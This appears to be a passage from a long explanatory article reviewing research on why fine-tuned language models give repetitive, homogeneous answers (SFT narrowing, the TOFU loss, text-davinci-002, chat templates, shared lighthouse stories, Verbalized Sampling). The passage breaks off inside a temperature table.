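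The model was Mistral NeMo, from Mistral AI and NVIDIA. Klypa and Cherednichenko list it, along with OLMo-2-13B and Pythia-12B, among the models that had completed only pre-training. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B and Phi-4-14B, whose developers may have post-trained them in ways that are hard to trace. On a story task, Qwen kept generating step-by-step reasoning without being instructed to, and it was the only model whose output didn't become less varied after supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

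Ten replies are a small sample, and Klypa and Cherednichenko chose them as an illustration, but their measurements show the same pattern. They gave each model 129 short everyday requests and sampled ten replies to each at a temperature of 1. After SFT, the overlap in words and phrases between replies more than tripled in all three purely pre-trained models. Pythia's pre-training text dates from 2020 or earlier, so its repetition can't come from ChatGPT transcripts on the web.

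### How example answers narrow a model

Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the narrowing to "forgetting", in which the model loses what it learned in pre-training, and "ignorance", in which it neglects rare patterns in the example answers.

Suppose a base model tells 100 jokes, each 1% of the time. The fine-tuning set contains 20 jokes: the atoms joke eight times, the séance joke seven times and five others once each. After training to match these shares, the model should tell the atoms joke 40% of the time, the séance joke 35% and each of the five others 5%. The probabilities of the remaining 93 jokes fall towards zero because no example raises them, even though nobody marked those jokes as bad. This forgetting increases the chance that two replies contain the same joke from 1% to about 30%.

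The model's replies narrow further because it doesn't fully learn the rare jokes. Fine-tuning is short (a single pass through the data in these experiments), and the model trains on the atoms joke eight times as often as on any of the rare ones. If the trained model tells each rare joke only 2% of the time and the two common ones 48% and 42% of the time, two replies will contain the same joke about 41% of the time.

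How often a model repeats a joke depends heavily on the example answers. If all 20 had been different jokes, a model that matched them exactly would repeat itself only 5% of the time. Olmo 3 Think lost most of its variety during SFT, where it learned from examples written by only two other models.

### A loss that protects rare answers

To counter both effects, Klypa and Cherednichenko designed a training loss called Tempered Focal loss, or TOFU. It changes ordinary SFT in two ways.

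To reduce forgetting, TOFU sharpens the model's probabilities, as a temperature of 0.8 would, before comparing them with the example answer. The sharpened probabilities reach the target while the model's actual probabilities are still flatter, so training takes less probability away from other answers. This step comes from an earlier method, GEM, which Klypa and Cherednichenko prove is equivalent to cross-entropy on the sharpened probabilities.

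Against ignorance, TOFU multiplies each update by a weight borrowed from computer vision:

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

Here p is the probability that the model already gives to the correct token, and γ is 3. The weight is about 0.004 at p = 0.9 and about 1.3 at p = 0.1. A token with a probability of 0.9 therefore has hardly any effect on training, and one with a probability of 0.1 counts more than 300 times as much.

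The table shows results for the three purely pre-trained models on the 129 everyday requests. Overlap runs from 0 to 100, where higher values mean more repetitive replies. An AI judge rated quality from 0 to 5.

| Model | Overlap: base | Overlap: ordinary SFT | Overlap: TOFU | Quality: base | Quality: ordinary SFT | Quality: TOFU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 12.7 | 44.5 | 21.2 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
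| OLMo-2 13B | 13.9 | 45.0 | 21.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 8.4 | 35.9 | 16.1 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

Compared with ordinary SFT, TOFU cut the overlap by more than half and lowered quality by 0.2 to 0.3 points. On NoveltyBench, Mistral NeMo gave an average of 8.2 different answers in ten replies with TOFU and 6.6 with ordinary SFT. Its jokes also became more varied with TOFU, but some no longer worked as jokes, and a measure of word overlap counts those as variety too. For example, the model wrote that an alligator in a vest is "an investigator", which works, but also that firefighters fight because they have nine lives.

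Raising the sampling temperature might give some of this gain without a new loss. If training reached its exact optimum, the sharpening step alone would have the same effect as sampling an ordinary fine-tuned model at a temperature of 1.25 (1 divided by 0.8). Klypa and Cherednichenko acknowledge this equivalence but argue that short fine-tuning never reaches the optimum, so the two models differ in practice. In the creative tests, however, they sampled every model at a temperature of 1. Sampling the ordinary model at 1.25 would show how much TOFU adds beyond a higher temperature.

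This also weakens the evidence for the two mechanisms. Klypa and Cherednichenko cite the fact that each half of TOFU improves variety when used alone as support for both forgetting and ignorance. But anything that flattens a model's probabilities will make its replies overlap less, whatever made them narrow.

### The case of text-davinci-002

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, one of the best-known early descriptions of mode collapse in a language model, blamed RLHF for the behaviour of a model that had never been trained with it. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who had worked at the AI safety company Conjecture, published it in November 2022. It described the odd habits of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that follows instructions, and compared it mainly with davinci, the original GPT-3 base model.

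When Janus asked "Are bugs real?" at a temperature of 1, text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there was no one answer, and it gave many of the tokens a probability above 99%. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed the answer little, and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

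Janus first suspected that the model had overfitted to its fine-tuning examples. These might have included many careful answers to controversial questions, and a question about bugs could look similar enough to trigger one. Janus then had the model continue a story, in the style of the web forum 4chan, about a lawyer hired to represent Google's chatbot LaMDA. The narrator kept walking out at nearly the same point. The fine-tuning data seemed unlikely to contain stories like this, so Janus decided that overfitting wasn't enough to explain the behaviour. The post's original title ended with "due to RLHF".

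Several sources then told Janus that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on this model. Janus changed the title and published the correction separately as *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. In a comment there, a reader linked to OpenAI's new description of its models. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with a method it called FeedME, which is SFT on human-written answers and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI used RLHF to train that model's successor, text-davinci-003, as Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* also explains.

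Janus couldn't remember how the assumption had become a certainty, and had discussed the model with dozens of people over several months without anyone objecting. RLHF was an attractive explanation because reinforcement learning often does make a model's output less varied. But SFT can have the same effect, so nobody could tell from the replies alone which method OpenAI had used. Any explanation of a commercial model's behavior has the same weakness if it depends on a guess about how the company trained it.

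A follow-up from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, repeated some of the tests on text-davinci-003. The strong preference for 97 was gone, and across four prompts the base model's choices weren't consistently more varied than those of the two trained models. The follow-up suggests that the KL penalty may explain this, since ordinary SFT has no such penalty. At a temperature of 0.3, the old davinci model also had somebody leave in six of ten continuations of the lawyer story. So the story that made Janus doubt the fine-tuning explanation may have had little to do with fine-tuning.

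These results don't rule out RLHF as a cause of repetition, because a few prompts about random numbers are a narrow test. One commenter who wrote a lot of poetry with both models found text-davinci-003 much more monotonous than text-davinci-002. The commenter also pointed out that the follow-up measured variety one token at a time, which can miss repetition on a larger scale. Stories from an earlier RLHF model, for example, could take many different turns and still all end in a wedding party.

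### The effect of the chat template

Janus also noticed that text-davinci-002 spread its random numbers fairly evenly when the prompt imitated a Python interpreter, but much less evenly when the same code appeared inside a chat.

Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested this more systematically in *The Price of Format*. A chat model normally receives each request inside a template with the same turn markers as its SFT examples. The researchers gave five chat models the same requests both inside the full template and as bare instructions, on nine tasks, at a temperature of 1. The replies were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons.

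The difference was often large. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct completed short stories from a collection called ROCStories, the average distance between the embeddings of its replies was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. For Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a version of Tulu 3 from before its preference training, the figures were 0.39 and 0.56. Yun and colleagues also collected 1,024 made-up news headlines in each format. Nearly all the headlines written with the template were about science, while those written from the bare instruction also covered sport, health and politics.

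The dialogue format seems to matter more than the exact markers. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones, or keeping just the words "user" and "assistant", restored only part of the variety.

A template doesn't have this effect on a model that has never seen one, so it most likely triggers habits learned in fine-tuning. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model, with 3 billion parameters, on Tulu 3's example answers. The fine-tuned model solved 39% of a set of school mathematics problems with the template and 24% with bare instructions, while the base model solved 26%. On a test of following precise instructions, the fine-tuned model scored 31% with the template and 16% without it, and the base model scored 18%. Without the template, the fine-tuned model performed much like its base model on these tests, so some of the variety it regained probably came with the base model's faults.

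Yun and colleagues also fine-tuned a version without any template, and they conclude that it was about as varied as the template-trained model with bare prompts. That holds for some tasks, but hardly for the ROCStories completions, where the average distance was 0.36 for the template-trained model with its template, 0.47 for the same model with a bare prompt, and 0.40 for the version trained without a template. On this task, a bare prompt seems to increase variety mostly because it differs from the prompts used in training.

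This complicates Klypa and Cherednichenko's comparison of base and fine-tuned models. On their story task, the base models received only the opening of a story, while the fine-tuned models received it inside an instruction template. Part of the measured loss may therefore depend on the format. The comparison between ordinary SFT and TOFU avoids this problem because both used the same template.

### Preferences at second hand

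Human preferences can still influence a model that learns only from example answers, because people often choose those answers or a preference-trained model writes them. Mistral NeMo, for example, learned its jokes from Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 examples whose answers Stanford researchers generated with text-davinci-003, a model trained with RLHF. Klypa and Cherednichenko's results show that a model can become repetitive without any preference training of its own, but they can't rule out that Mistral NeMo copied jokes that text-davinci-003 repeated because of RLHF.

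They repeated their experiments on examples from UltraFeedback, where preferences have a more direct influence. For each prompt, they kept only the answer that an AI judge had scored highest, provided it scored at least 7. Ordinary SFT on these answers narrowed the models about as much as SFT on Alpaca did.

Human labelers selected the samples used to train text-davinci-002. Jan Leike of OpenAI said the highly rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. He didn't specify how OpenAI had trained those earlier models. A commenter on the *Update* pointed out that if RLHF models wrote the samples and already had the same fixed answers, then those answers came from RLHF and SFT only copied them.

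The Conjecture follow-up objects that text-davinci-003, an RLHF model, doesn't share the preference for 97. This is weak evidence about where the preference came from, because text-davinci-003 came out after text-davinci-002 and can't have written the examples used to train text-davinci-002.

Selecting answers for training can also narrow a model without any reinforcement learning. Suppose a model tells a familiar joke and a new one equally often, and labelers give top marks to the familiar joke 30% of the time and to the new one 20% of the time. The familiar joke then makes up 60% of the selected answers. If the next model learns to match these answers and labelers select from its output in the same way, the share rises to about 69%. After five rounds it is 88%. Each round multiplies the odds of the familiar joke by only 1.5, much less than RLHF with a small β can in one round, but the effect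 builds up whenever developers train new models on the best answers of old ones.

To rule out this route, a developer could fine-tune Pythia, whose pre-training text predates ChatGPT, on answers that people wrote and nobody selected for quality. If the model still told the same few jokes, the remaining possible causes would be the writers' favourite jokes, the most common jokes in its pre-training text, and the narrowing effect of SFT itself.

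## Why models from different companies give the same answers

In StefanHex's small test, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all told the joke about atoms. Post-training narrows each model separately, which doesn't explain why different companies' models settle on the same answer. OpenAI's model could have ended up with the scarecrow joke and Google's with a joke about cheese.

### One metaphor from many models

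*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) looked for this kind of sameness in more than 70 models and concentrates on 25 of them. The researchers built Infinity-Chat, a set of about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with GPT-4, and used 100 of those requests for the main tests. Each of the 25 models answered each of the 100 requests 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9.

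Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. They turned the 1,250 replies into embeddings and plotted them in two dimensions. Most fell into a large cluster around "time is a river", and others formed a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

The researchers compared replies across all 100 requests using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way. Randomly paired replies score between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity of its replies was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The average was 0.81 between OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and both began phrases with "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a range of phone cases. So a model's replies are somewhat more similar to each other than to those of other companies'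 models, although *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) summarizes the study as finding the opposite.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes much of this. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues obtained the original replies from 43 of the models and had a language model label what each reply compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of replies, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. One metaphor therefore dominates and many others are rare, and the weaver cluster is much less important than the plot suggests.

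This correction makes the agreement between models look stronger, at least for this request. Each model wrote 50 replies, so for 90.2% of all replies to use the river, at least 35 of the 43 models must have used it in at least half of theirs. But the choice of time as the topic favours agreement. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about 12 topics, the answers about time were among the least varied.

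They also object to using random pairs as the baseline. Those replies answer different requests and share no topic, so any two sensible answers to the same request will look similar by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. Half of these pairs had similarity scores above about 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, so some sameness remains after this correction. But an average of 0.71 between two companies' models is about what one would expect from replies with different ideas.

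Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar replies to each request and found that they came from about eight different models on average. If the models were indistinguishable, these would be like 50 replies drawn at random, which would come from about 22 models. Eight is well above the one model expected if every model kept to its own answers, but nobody knows how many would be normal for 25 independent writers.

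### Comparing models with people

People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does the same may just be writing like a person. To check this, researchers need human answers to the same requests.

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models. The tasks were to list unusual uses for everyday objects, write a chain of up to 20 associated words, and name ten words as unrelated as possible. *PNAS Nexus* published the study in March 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*.

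For the main comparison in the preprint, Wenger and Kenett used one model from each of seven developers. They measured the average distance between the embeddings of two models' answers and between the embeddings of two people's answers.

| Test | Distance between models | Distance between people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unusual uses | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Chain of words | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated words | 0.67 | 0.82 |

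The models' answers were more alike than people's on every test, even though the models scored slightly higher for individual originality on two of the three. Wenger and Kenett worried that the models' answers might look alike because they were phrased similarly, so they also compared only one-word uses. The gap shrank, but the distance between answers was still 0.71 for models and 0.85 for people.

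Part of the gap may arise because the 102 people each had their own experiences, while the seven models were all told to be "a helpful assistant". Telling the models to be as novel and bold as possible raised the distance between their answers on the unusual-uses test to 0.58, still well below the human figure.

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, made a similar comparison for fiction. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur writers, along with stories people posted in response, and had ten models write stories from the same prompts. Annotators then read a reference story and decided which of two other stories had the more similar narrative. When the reference came from one model and the choice was between a person's story and another model's, the annotators chose the model's story 91% of the time.

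The researchers then automated the judgments to cover all ten models. When the reference was a person's story, the method rated another person's story as more similar to it than a model's story 31% of the time. If people's stories were as similar to each other as to the models', the figure would be 50%.

Thennal D K and Hatzel suggest that this happens because the strongest models converge on a generic, "mean" story. To illustrate, if human stories were points spread evenly around a circle and every model's story were at the centre, each human story would be closer to the centre than to two-thirds of the other human stories. A model's story can therefore resemble each human story fairly well even though the models together miss nearly all the variety.

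They also tested two common remedies. One was raising the temperature, which they varied from 0.2 to 1.0 for Olmo 3 Instruct after each stage of post-training. A higher temperature made the model's stories noticeably less alike after SFT alone, but it made little difference after DPO or reinforcement learning.

The other was negative prompting, in which the models took turns writing, and each saw all the earlier model-written stories and had to write something as different as possible. Each model's stories became less alike, but the models' stories still resembled one another more than they resembled human ones. The method records only which of two stories is closer to the reference, not how close it is, so the models' stories could have become more varied in ways the result doesn't show.

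### A lighthouse keeper called Elias

The story study shows that models write alike, but it doesn't show where their shared stories come from. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) tried to trace one shared story to its source. They sent requests such as "Write a story" to small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI and collected 5,000 stories from each.

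Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2% featured a lighthouse and 26.5% a character called Elias. Other common names were Mara and Elara. More than half of the stories by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". At least one of eleven recurring words like these appeared in 88.3% of the stories.

Hamilton and Mimno kept only words that at least half of the models used, so the list makes the models look more alike than they are. But the lighthouses must come from more than one company's models. Each model wrote a quarter of the stories, so even if two models had put a lighthouse in every story, only 50% of the stories would have had one.

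They then looked for the words in published novels and in Olmo 3's training data. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Published novels | Fiction in pre-training | Fiction in post-training | Generated stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 5,200 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |
| Lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 |
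| Keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 1,495 |

The 11 words are far less common in all of these sources than in the generated stories. Even in Olmo's post-training data, only about 3,000 of roughly 79,000 stories contain any of them. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that a few examples have had a disproportionate influence.

The influence may be less disproportionate than it looks. Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction, where the request often specifies the characters and setting. A request to "write a story" specifies neither, so it should be compared with training examples whose requests were equally open. If lighthouses are common in those examples, a model could learn to put them in its stories by ordinary imitation.

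The evidence that preference training is responsible is indirect. The core words appear in 3.0% of the stories used for SFT, 8.0% of those used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. But Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each preference pair. If the rejected answers mention lighthouses just as often, DPO wouldn't teach the model to prefer lighthouses. They also didn't sample Olmo's own stories after each stage, so they can't tell at which stage Elias became common.

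They speculate that training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the post-training stories, and leaves them with the safest stories. Every large company has reason to avoid both, so their models could become alike without any copying. This would explain why the stories are harmless, but it would not explain as well why so many involve a lighthouse.

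### What the companies share

The most obvious thing models share is pre-training data. Many developers use text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* lists this overlap as a likely cause of similar answers, along with similar designs and fine-tuning methods. Shared web text easily explains the river metaphor, since people have used it for centuries and any model trained on their writing should use it often. It doesn't explain the name Elara well, because the name is rare in web fiction.

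Wenger and Kenett found that the average distance between five of Meta's Llama models was 0.441, almost the same as the 0.445 between models from different developers. This suggests that what companies have in common matters more than their differences, but with so few models, the test had little chance of detecting a real difference.

Training on other models' output is a better explanation for Elara. The name doesn't appear in the novels, but it appears 108 times per million words in the post-training fiction. Other language models wrote many of Olmo 3's example answers, so one model may have started using the name and others may have learned it from that model's answers. There is less evidence of this for the lighthouse, which is only about twice as common in the post-training fiction as in the novels.

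*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that between 2024 and 2026, each model's answers became more alike on 25 measures of content and form, but different models did not become more like one another. If copying were steadily making models more alike, similarity between companies should have risen with each generation. Copying could still have made models similar before 2024, or other changes could have masked its effect. A direct test would check whether a model resembles the models that wrote its training examples more than it resembles others of similar ability.

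Shared preference data could also lead different models to the same answers. Developers of open models often reuse public datasets such as UltraFeedback, and Hamilton and Mimno think all current models have probably learned from the kind of data that contains the core words. For commercial models this is a guess, because the companies keep their preference data private.

### Judges with the same taste

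Even companies with separate preference data could train their models toward the same answers if their reward models or AI judges score answers similarly. Jiang and colleagues examined how well reward models and AI judges score answers that people like equally. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies and 25 human judgments for each of 500 pairs of replies, and compared them with scores from six reward models and four AI judges, and with perplexity computed by 56 language models.

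The automatic scores matched human ratings less closely for replies that people rated about equally and for replies they disagreed on. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models give different scores to answers of similar quality, which would lead training to favour one answer over others about as good.

But the correlation would fall among similar replies even if the reward models were no less accurate there. A thermometer that is often wrong by two degrees can still show the change of seasons, but it is nearly useless for ranking the days of a mild week. Measuring how far a reward model's scores differ among equally rated replies would be more informative. To explain why models from different companies give the same answers, researchers would also need to know whether different reward models favour the same reply, because unrelated errors would push the models in different directions.

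*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that models share a taste in jokes. In the party game *Cards Against Humanity*, players complete a sentence with whichever card they find funniest. The researchers took 4,947 rounds that people had played online, each with a choice of ten cards. They had models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek play every round twice. All five models gave usable answers in 9,612 of the resulting 9,894 rounds.

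The models chose the same card as the human player 13% to 18% of the time, compared with 10% for random choice. Pairs of different models agreed 21% to 45% of the time. A model agreed with its own earlier choice only 50% to 63% of the time, so the most similar pair came fairly close to the agreement expected between two runs of the same model.

Shared subject preferences explain this agreement better than position bias does, since four of the five models chose cards about bodily functions and sex more often than people did. Fettach and colleagues attribute part of the agreement to position bias, because some models favour certain places in the list. This is unlikely, because they shuffled the cards between runs and compared one model's choice in one run with another model's choice in the other. A habit of picking the third card should therefore make two models agree less often.

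The comparison with people is harder to interpret because each round records only one player's choice, and two people might also agree less than 20% of the time. A rule that always picked the card people had chosen most often in other rounds would have matched the player 19% of the time, slightly better than any of the models. So the models seem to miss something about what players find funny, but the study can't show whether the models agree with each other more than people do.

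This evidence doesn't show that shared taste causes shared jokes. The models were choosing rude cards in a game, not judging answers for another model's training. Their tastes could also come from the same web text and example answers that make their replies similar. To test whether AI judges spread jokes, a developer could train copies of one model with judges from different companies and see whether the copies still have the same favourite jokes.

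### What sharpening predicts

Preference training could also turn a modest overlap between base models into a large one, even if companies shared no preference data or judges. If two base models have the same most likely answer, sharpening makes that answer more likely in both.

Suppose two companies' base models know the same four coffee jokes. One tells them with probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and the other with 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15. If each model tells one joke, the two jokes will match 28% of the time. If we raise each probability to the power of 6.7, as in the earlier worked example, and rescale each model's probabilities to sum to 1, the jokes will match about 73% of the time, even though neither company copied the other.

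This works only if the models have the same likeliest joke. If the second model's probabilities were 0.30, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10, the jokes would match 29% of the time before sharpening and 22% afterwards, because each model would mostly repeat a different joke. So if sharpening is the cause, models from different companies should become more alike on requests where their base models agree on the likeliest answer, and often less alike where they don't.

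No one appears to have isolated sharpening, in which preference training makes a model's most common answers even more common, as the cause of sameness across companies. To test it, a researcher would need to take base models from several developers, record the requests on which their most common answers agree or differ, and then give all the models the same preference training. If the models converged only on requests where those answers already agreed, that would support sharpening. If they also converged on the other requests, the shared preference data would be the more likely cause.

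Existing results fit the prediction loosely. The river is probably a favourite of most base models, and most chat models use it. The three chat models StefanHex tested agreed on their first joke but mostly differed on the next five. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* reports that each model's own answers can become more alike without different models' answers becoming more alike. Stronger sharpening could produce this result if the models' favourites agree on some requests and differ on others.

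The lighthouse is harder to explain this way. If a base model rarely writes about lighthouse keepers, sharpening its distribution should make them rarer still. But a word's frequency in web fiction doesn't show how often a base model uses it when the request gives no subject, which Hamilton and Mimno didn't measure. SFT could also have introduced the tendency to write about lighthouses, and preference training could then have strengthened it.

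## Asking for five jokes with their probabilities: can the variety be recovered?

Users can get more varied jokes from an existing chat model by changing the request. In Zhang and colleagues' method, Verbalized Sampling, the user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. The prompt also tells the model to sample from its full distribution, or only from replies with a probability below 0.10. The method needs no access to the model's weights or token probabilities, so it works with commercial models.

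The model writes the probabilities as ordinary text, and no software checks them against the token probabilities that it actually uses.

### One joke, a list or a distribution

The argument for the method starts from an extreme case, a model so collapsed that it always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Suppose its base model tells four coffee jokes with probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. When asked for one joke, the collapsed model always tells the one with probability 0.40.

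A request for four jokes also returns the same reply every time, but that reply is a list. If the user picks one at random, each joke has a 25% chance of being chosen. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a list prompt can at best spread the probability evenly across the listed jokes.

A chat model asked for four jokes with their probabilities returns a fixed list. Suppose the base model tells those jokes with probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. If the chat model gives the same numbers and the user picks a joke at random according to them, each joke has exactly the same chance of coming up as it does in the base model. If each number is off by at most 0.05, each joke's chance is also off by at most 0.05.

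The proof shows that a collapsed model could reproduce its base model's distribution this way if the probabilities it writes are accurate, but it gives no reason to expect that they are.

To check the stated probabilities, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states and give a probability for each. They compared the answers with how often each state appears in RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents. The KL divergence from the web frequencies was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 and 0.12 for Claude, compared with 0.44 when either model gave a plain list. Repeated requests for a single state gave divergences of about 15 and 16.

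This is encouraging, but RedPajama is only a stand-in for the models' own training data. A state's frequency on the web may also differ from how often a base model gives it as an answer. A model could give California a high probability because the state is large and often discussed, without access to its own earlier distribution. Nobody has made the same comparison for jokes.

### Results for 100 joke prompts

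For the joke test, Zhang and colleagues took 100 topics from a Reddit forum for dad jokes and collected 30 jokes per topic from each of ten models. This took 30 separate requests with direct prompting, or six requests for five jokes each with lists. They measured variety as the average distance between the jokes' embeddings, expressed as a percentage, and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to score the jokes' quality.

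The table averages the results over the ten models.

| Request | Variety | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One joke, in a new chat each time | 30.0 | 84.0 |
| "Tell another joke" in the same chat | 57.6 | 84.2 |
| Five jokes | 57.5 | 83.9 |
| Five jokes with probabilities | 62.5 | 82.8 |

Verbalized Sampling roughly doubled the variety of jokes. Across jokes, poems and stories, the paper reports gains of 1.6 to 2.1 times over direct prompting. When asked five times for a joke about cars, one model produced the same joke each time, that the car got a flat tire because it ran over a fork in the road. With Verbalized Sampling, its five jokes included one about a Jedi who drives a Toy-Yoda and one about a sheep who drives a Lamb-orghini.

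But asking for a plain list, without probabilities, already provided about 85% of the average gain in variety, and so did asking for another joke in the same chat. In both cases, the earlier jokes are part of the text the model continues, and repeating one would be a poor continuation.

The scores also reward a model for putting different jokes in one list, even if it repeats that list every time. Suppose a model returns the same five jokes in each of six lists. Its 30 jokes form 435 pairs, of which only 75 consist of the same joke twice. If two different jokes on one topic have an average distance of 70%, the model scores 58%, about the same as the real models did with plain lists.

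The lists of at least some models did change between requests. The paper also reports a score for overlap in wording, which is 100 for identical texts, so identical lists would score at least 17 on average. Six of the ten models scored below 17 with plain lists. For the other four, the averages don't rule out heavy repetition. A better test would count the jokes in a second list that were missing from the first.

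The effect on quality varied a lot between models. With Verbalized Sampling, Llama 3.1 70B's score for joke quality fell from 84.3 to 76.4, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 77.8 to 83.9. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also the judge, however, so it was scoring its own jokes. GPT-4.1 lost less than a point on jokes but about five on poems. Longer lists tended to be more varied but lower in quality, and a user who wants only one joke has to wait for five.

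Zhang and colleagues report that more capable models gain 1.5 to 2 times as much from Verbalized Sampling as smaller ones, but their joke results don't show this. The method added 33 points of variety for GPT-4.1 and 37 for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, and about 37 for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even on poems, the basic version of the method helped GPT-4.1 less than GPT-4.1-mini, so the larger models' advantage came from Gemini.

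Users can also ask only for replies with a probability below a chosen threshold. The researchers tried thresholds down to 0.001, and lower ones generally gave more varied jokes, poems and stories. On questions with a limited set of answers, a threshold of 0.1 helped, but thresholds below 0.01 often produced empty replies.

The threshold probably works as a request for something unusual, because taken literally it would exclude only a few heavily favoured jokes. A model can word a typical joke in many ways, and most exact wordings have a probability far below 0.10.

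### How much do the probabilities add?

People also rated how different the replies were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Each kind of writing came from a single model, with 30 pairs of replies for each kind of request.

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities | Share of the gain from the plain list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 | 93% |
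| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 | 35% |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 | 6% |

For jokes, adding probabilities raised the rating by only 0.08. With 30 pairs, moving two or three of them up one step would produce that difference, so it could easily be chance. The raters compared setups and punchlines and didn't judge whether the jokes were funny.

For stories, however, nearly all of the gain that raters found for DeepSeek-R1 came with the probabilities. In the embedding measurements for the same model, the plain list provided about 70% of the gain. The raters judged plot, while embeddings also reflect setting, names and style, so a list may change a story's details more than its plot.

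Besides asking for probabilities, the prompt in *Verbalized Sampling* differs from the plain list prompt by asking the model to sample at random from a distribution. Variety also rose when the prompt asked for a confidence or a perplexity instead of a probability, and no wording was clearly best overall. If the exact numbers caused the increase, the kind of number requested should matter more. A fourth condition, a list prompt with the instruction to sample at random but no numbers, would help separate the effect of the instruction from that of the numbers.

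An independent comparison, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), also found little benefit from asking for probabilities. On simple questions with many answers, it tested the original Verbalized Sampling prompt against a prompt that just asks for all the answers. With up to 100 answers, the plain prompt reached about 93% coverage with GPT-4o and 92% with a small Llama model, while the Verbalized Sampling prompt reached 78% and 89%. Some of this difference came from where the instructions were placed. When both versions were in the system prompt, the one with probabilities did slightly better for GPT-4o and clearly better for Llama.

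Asking for five jokes is therefore a good first step for someone who just wants different ones. Asking for probabilities too takes little effort and may help more with stories and poems.

### What recovery says about the cause

Verbalized Sampling shows that, after post-training, the models tested can still produce many jokes that they rarely tell in reply to an ordinary request. These jokes aren't necessarily new. In one example, the method replaced five versions of the atoms joke with a set that included the old joke about a ghost who orders vodka and a bartender who doesn't serve spirits.

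The method's success doesn't show why the model rarely told these jokes. The argument about the three kinds of prompt applies to any collapsed model, whatever caused the collapse. If SFT had made the atoms joke dominant, or if training had amplified a narrow majority's taste, a request for five jokes would still make the model produce four others.

In the Tulu 3 results, the variety of poems stayed at about 30% through the post-training stages with Verbalized Sampling. After DPO, the method retained 66.8% of the base model's variety, compared with 23.8% for direct prompting. But it already helped after SFT, before the model had trained on any preference pairs, when variety with direct prompting was 20.8%. Typicality bias in preference training could not have caused the narrowing that the method countered at that stage.

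A developer could test the link between Verbalized Sampling and typicality bias by training two copies of a model, one on preference pairs with the bias and one on pairs without it. If the bias is the main cause of the repetition, the copy trained without it should give varied jokes to ordinary requests and gain much less from Verbalized Sampling.

### Why a higher temperature disappoints

Raising the temperature seems like a more direct way to get variety, and it can add to the effect of Verbalized Sampling. Zhang and colleagues compared temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4 on poems by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across this range, Verbalized Sampling gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than direct prompting or plain lists.

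A calculation shows why raising the temperature adds so little variety to a very repetitive model's jokes. Suppose one token determines which of ten jokes the model tells. The most likely joke has a probability of 99%, and the other nine share the remaining 1%. The rest of the joke is 15 tokens long. At each of these, the right token has a probability of 99.9%, and 1,000 unsuitable ones share the other 0.1%.

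| Temperature | Share of the favourite | Chance that two refreshes match | Jokes without an unsuitable token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
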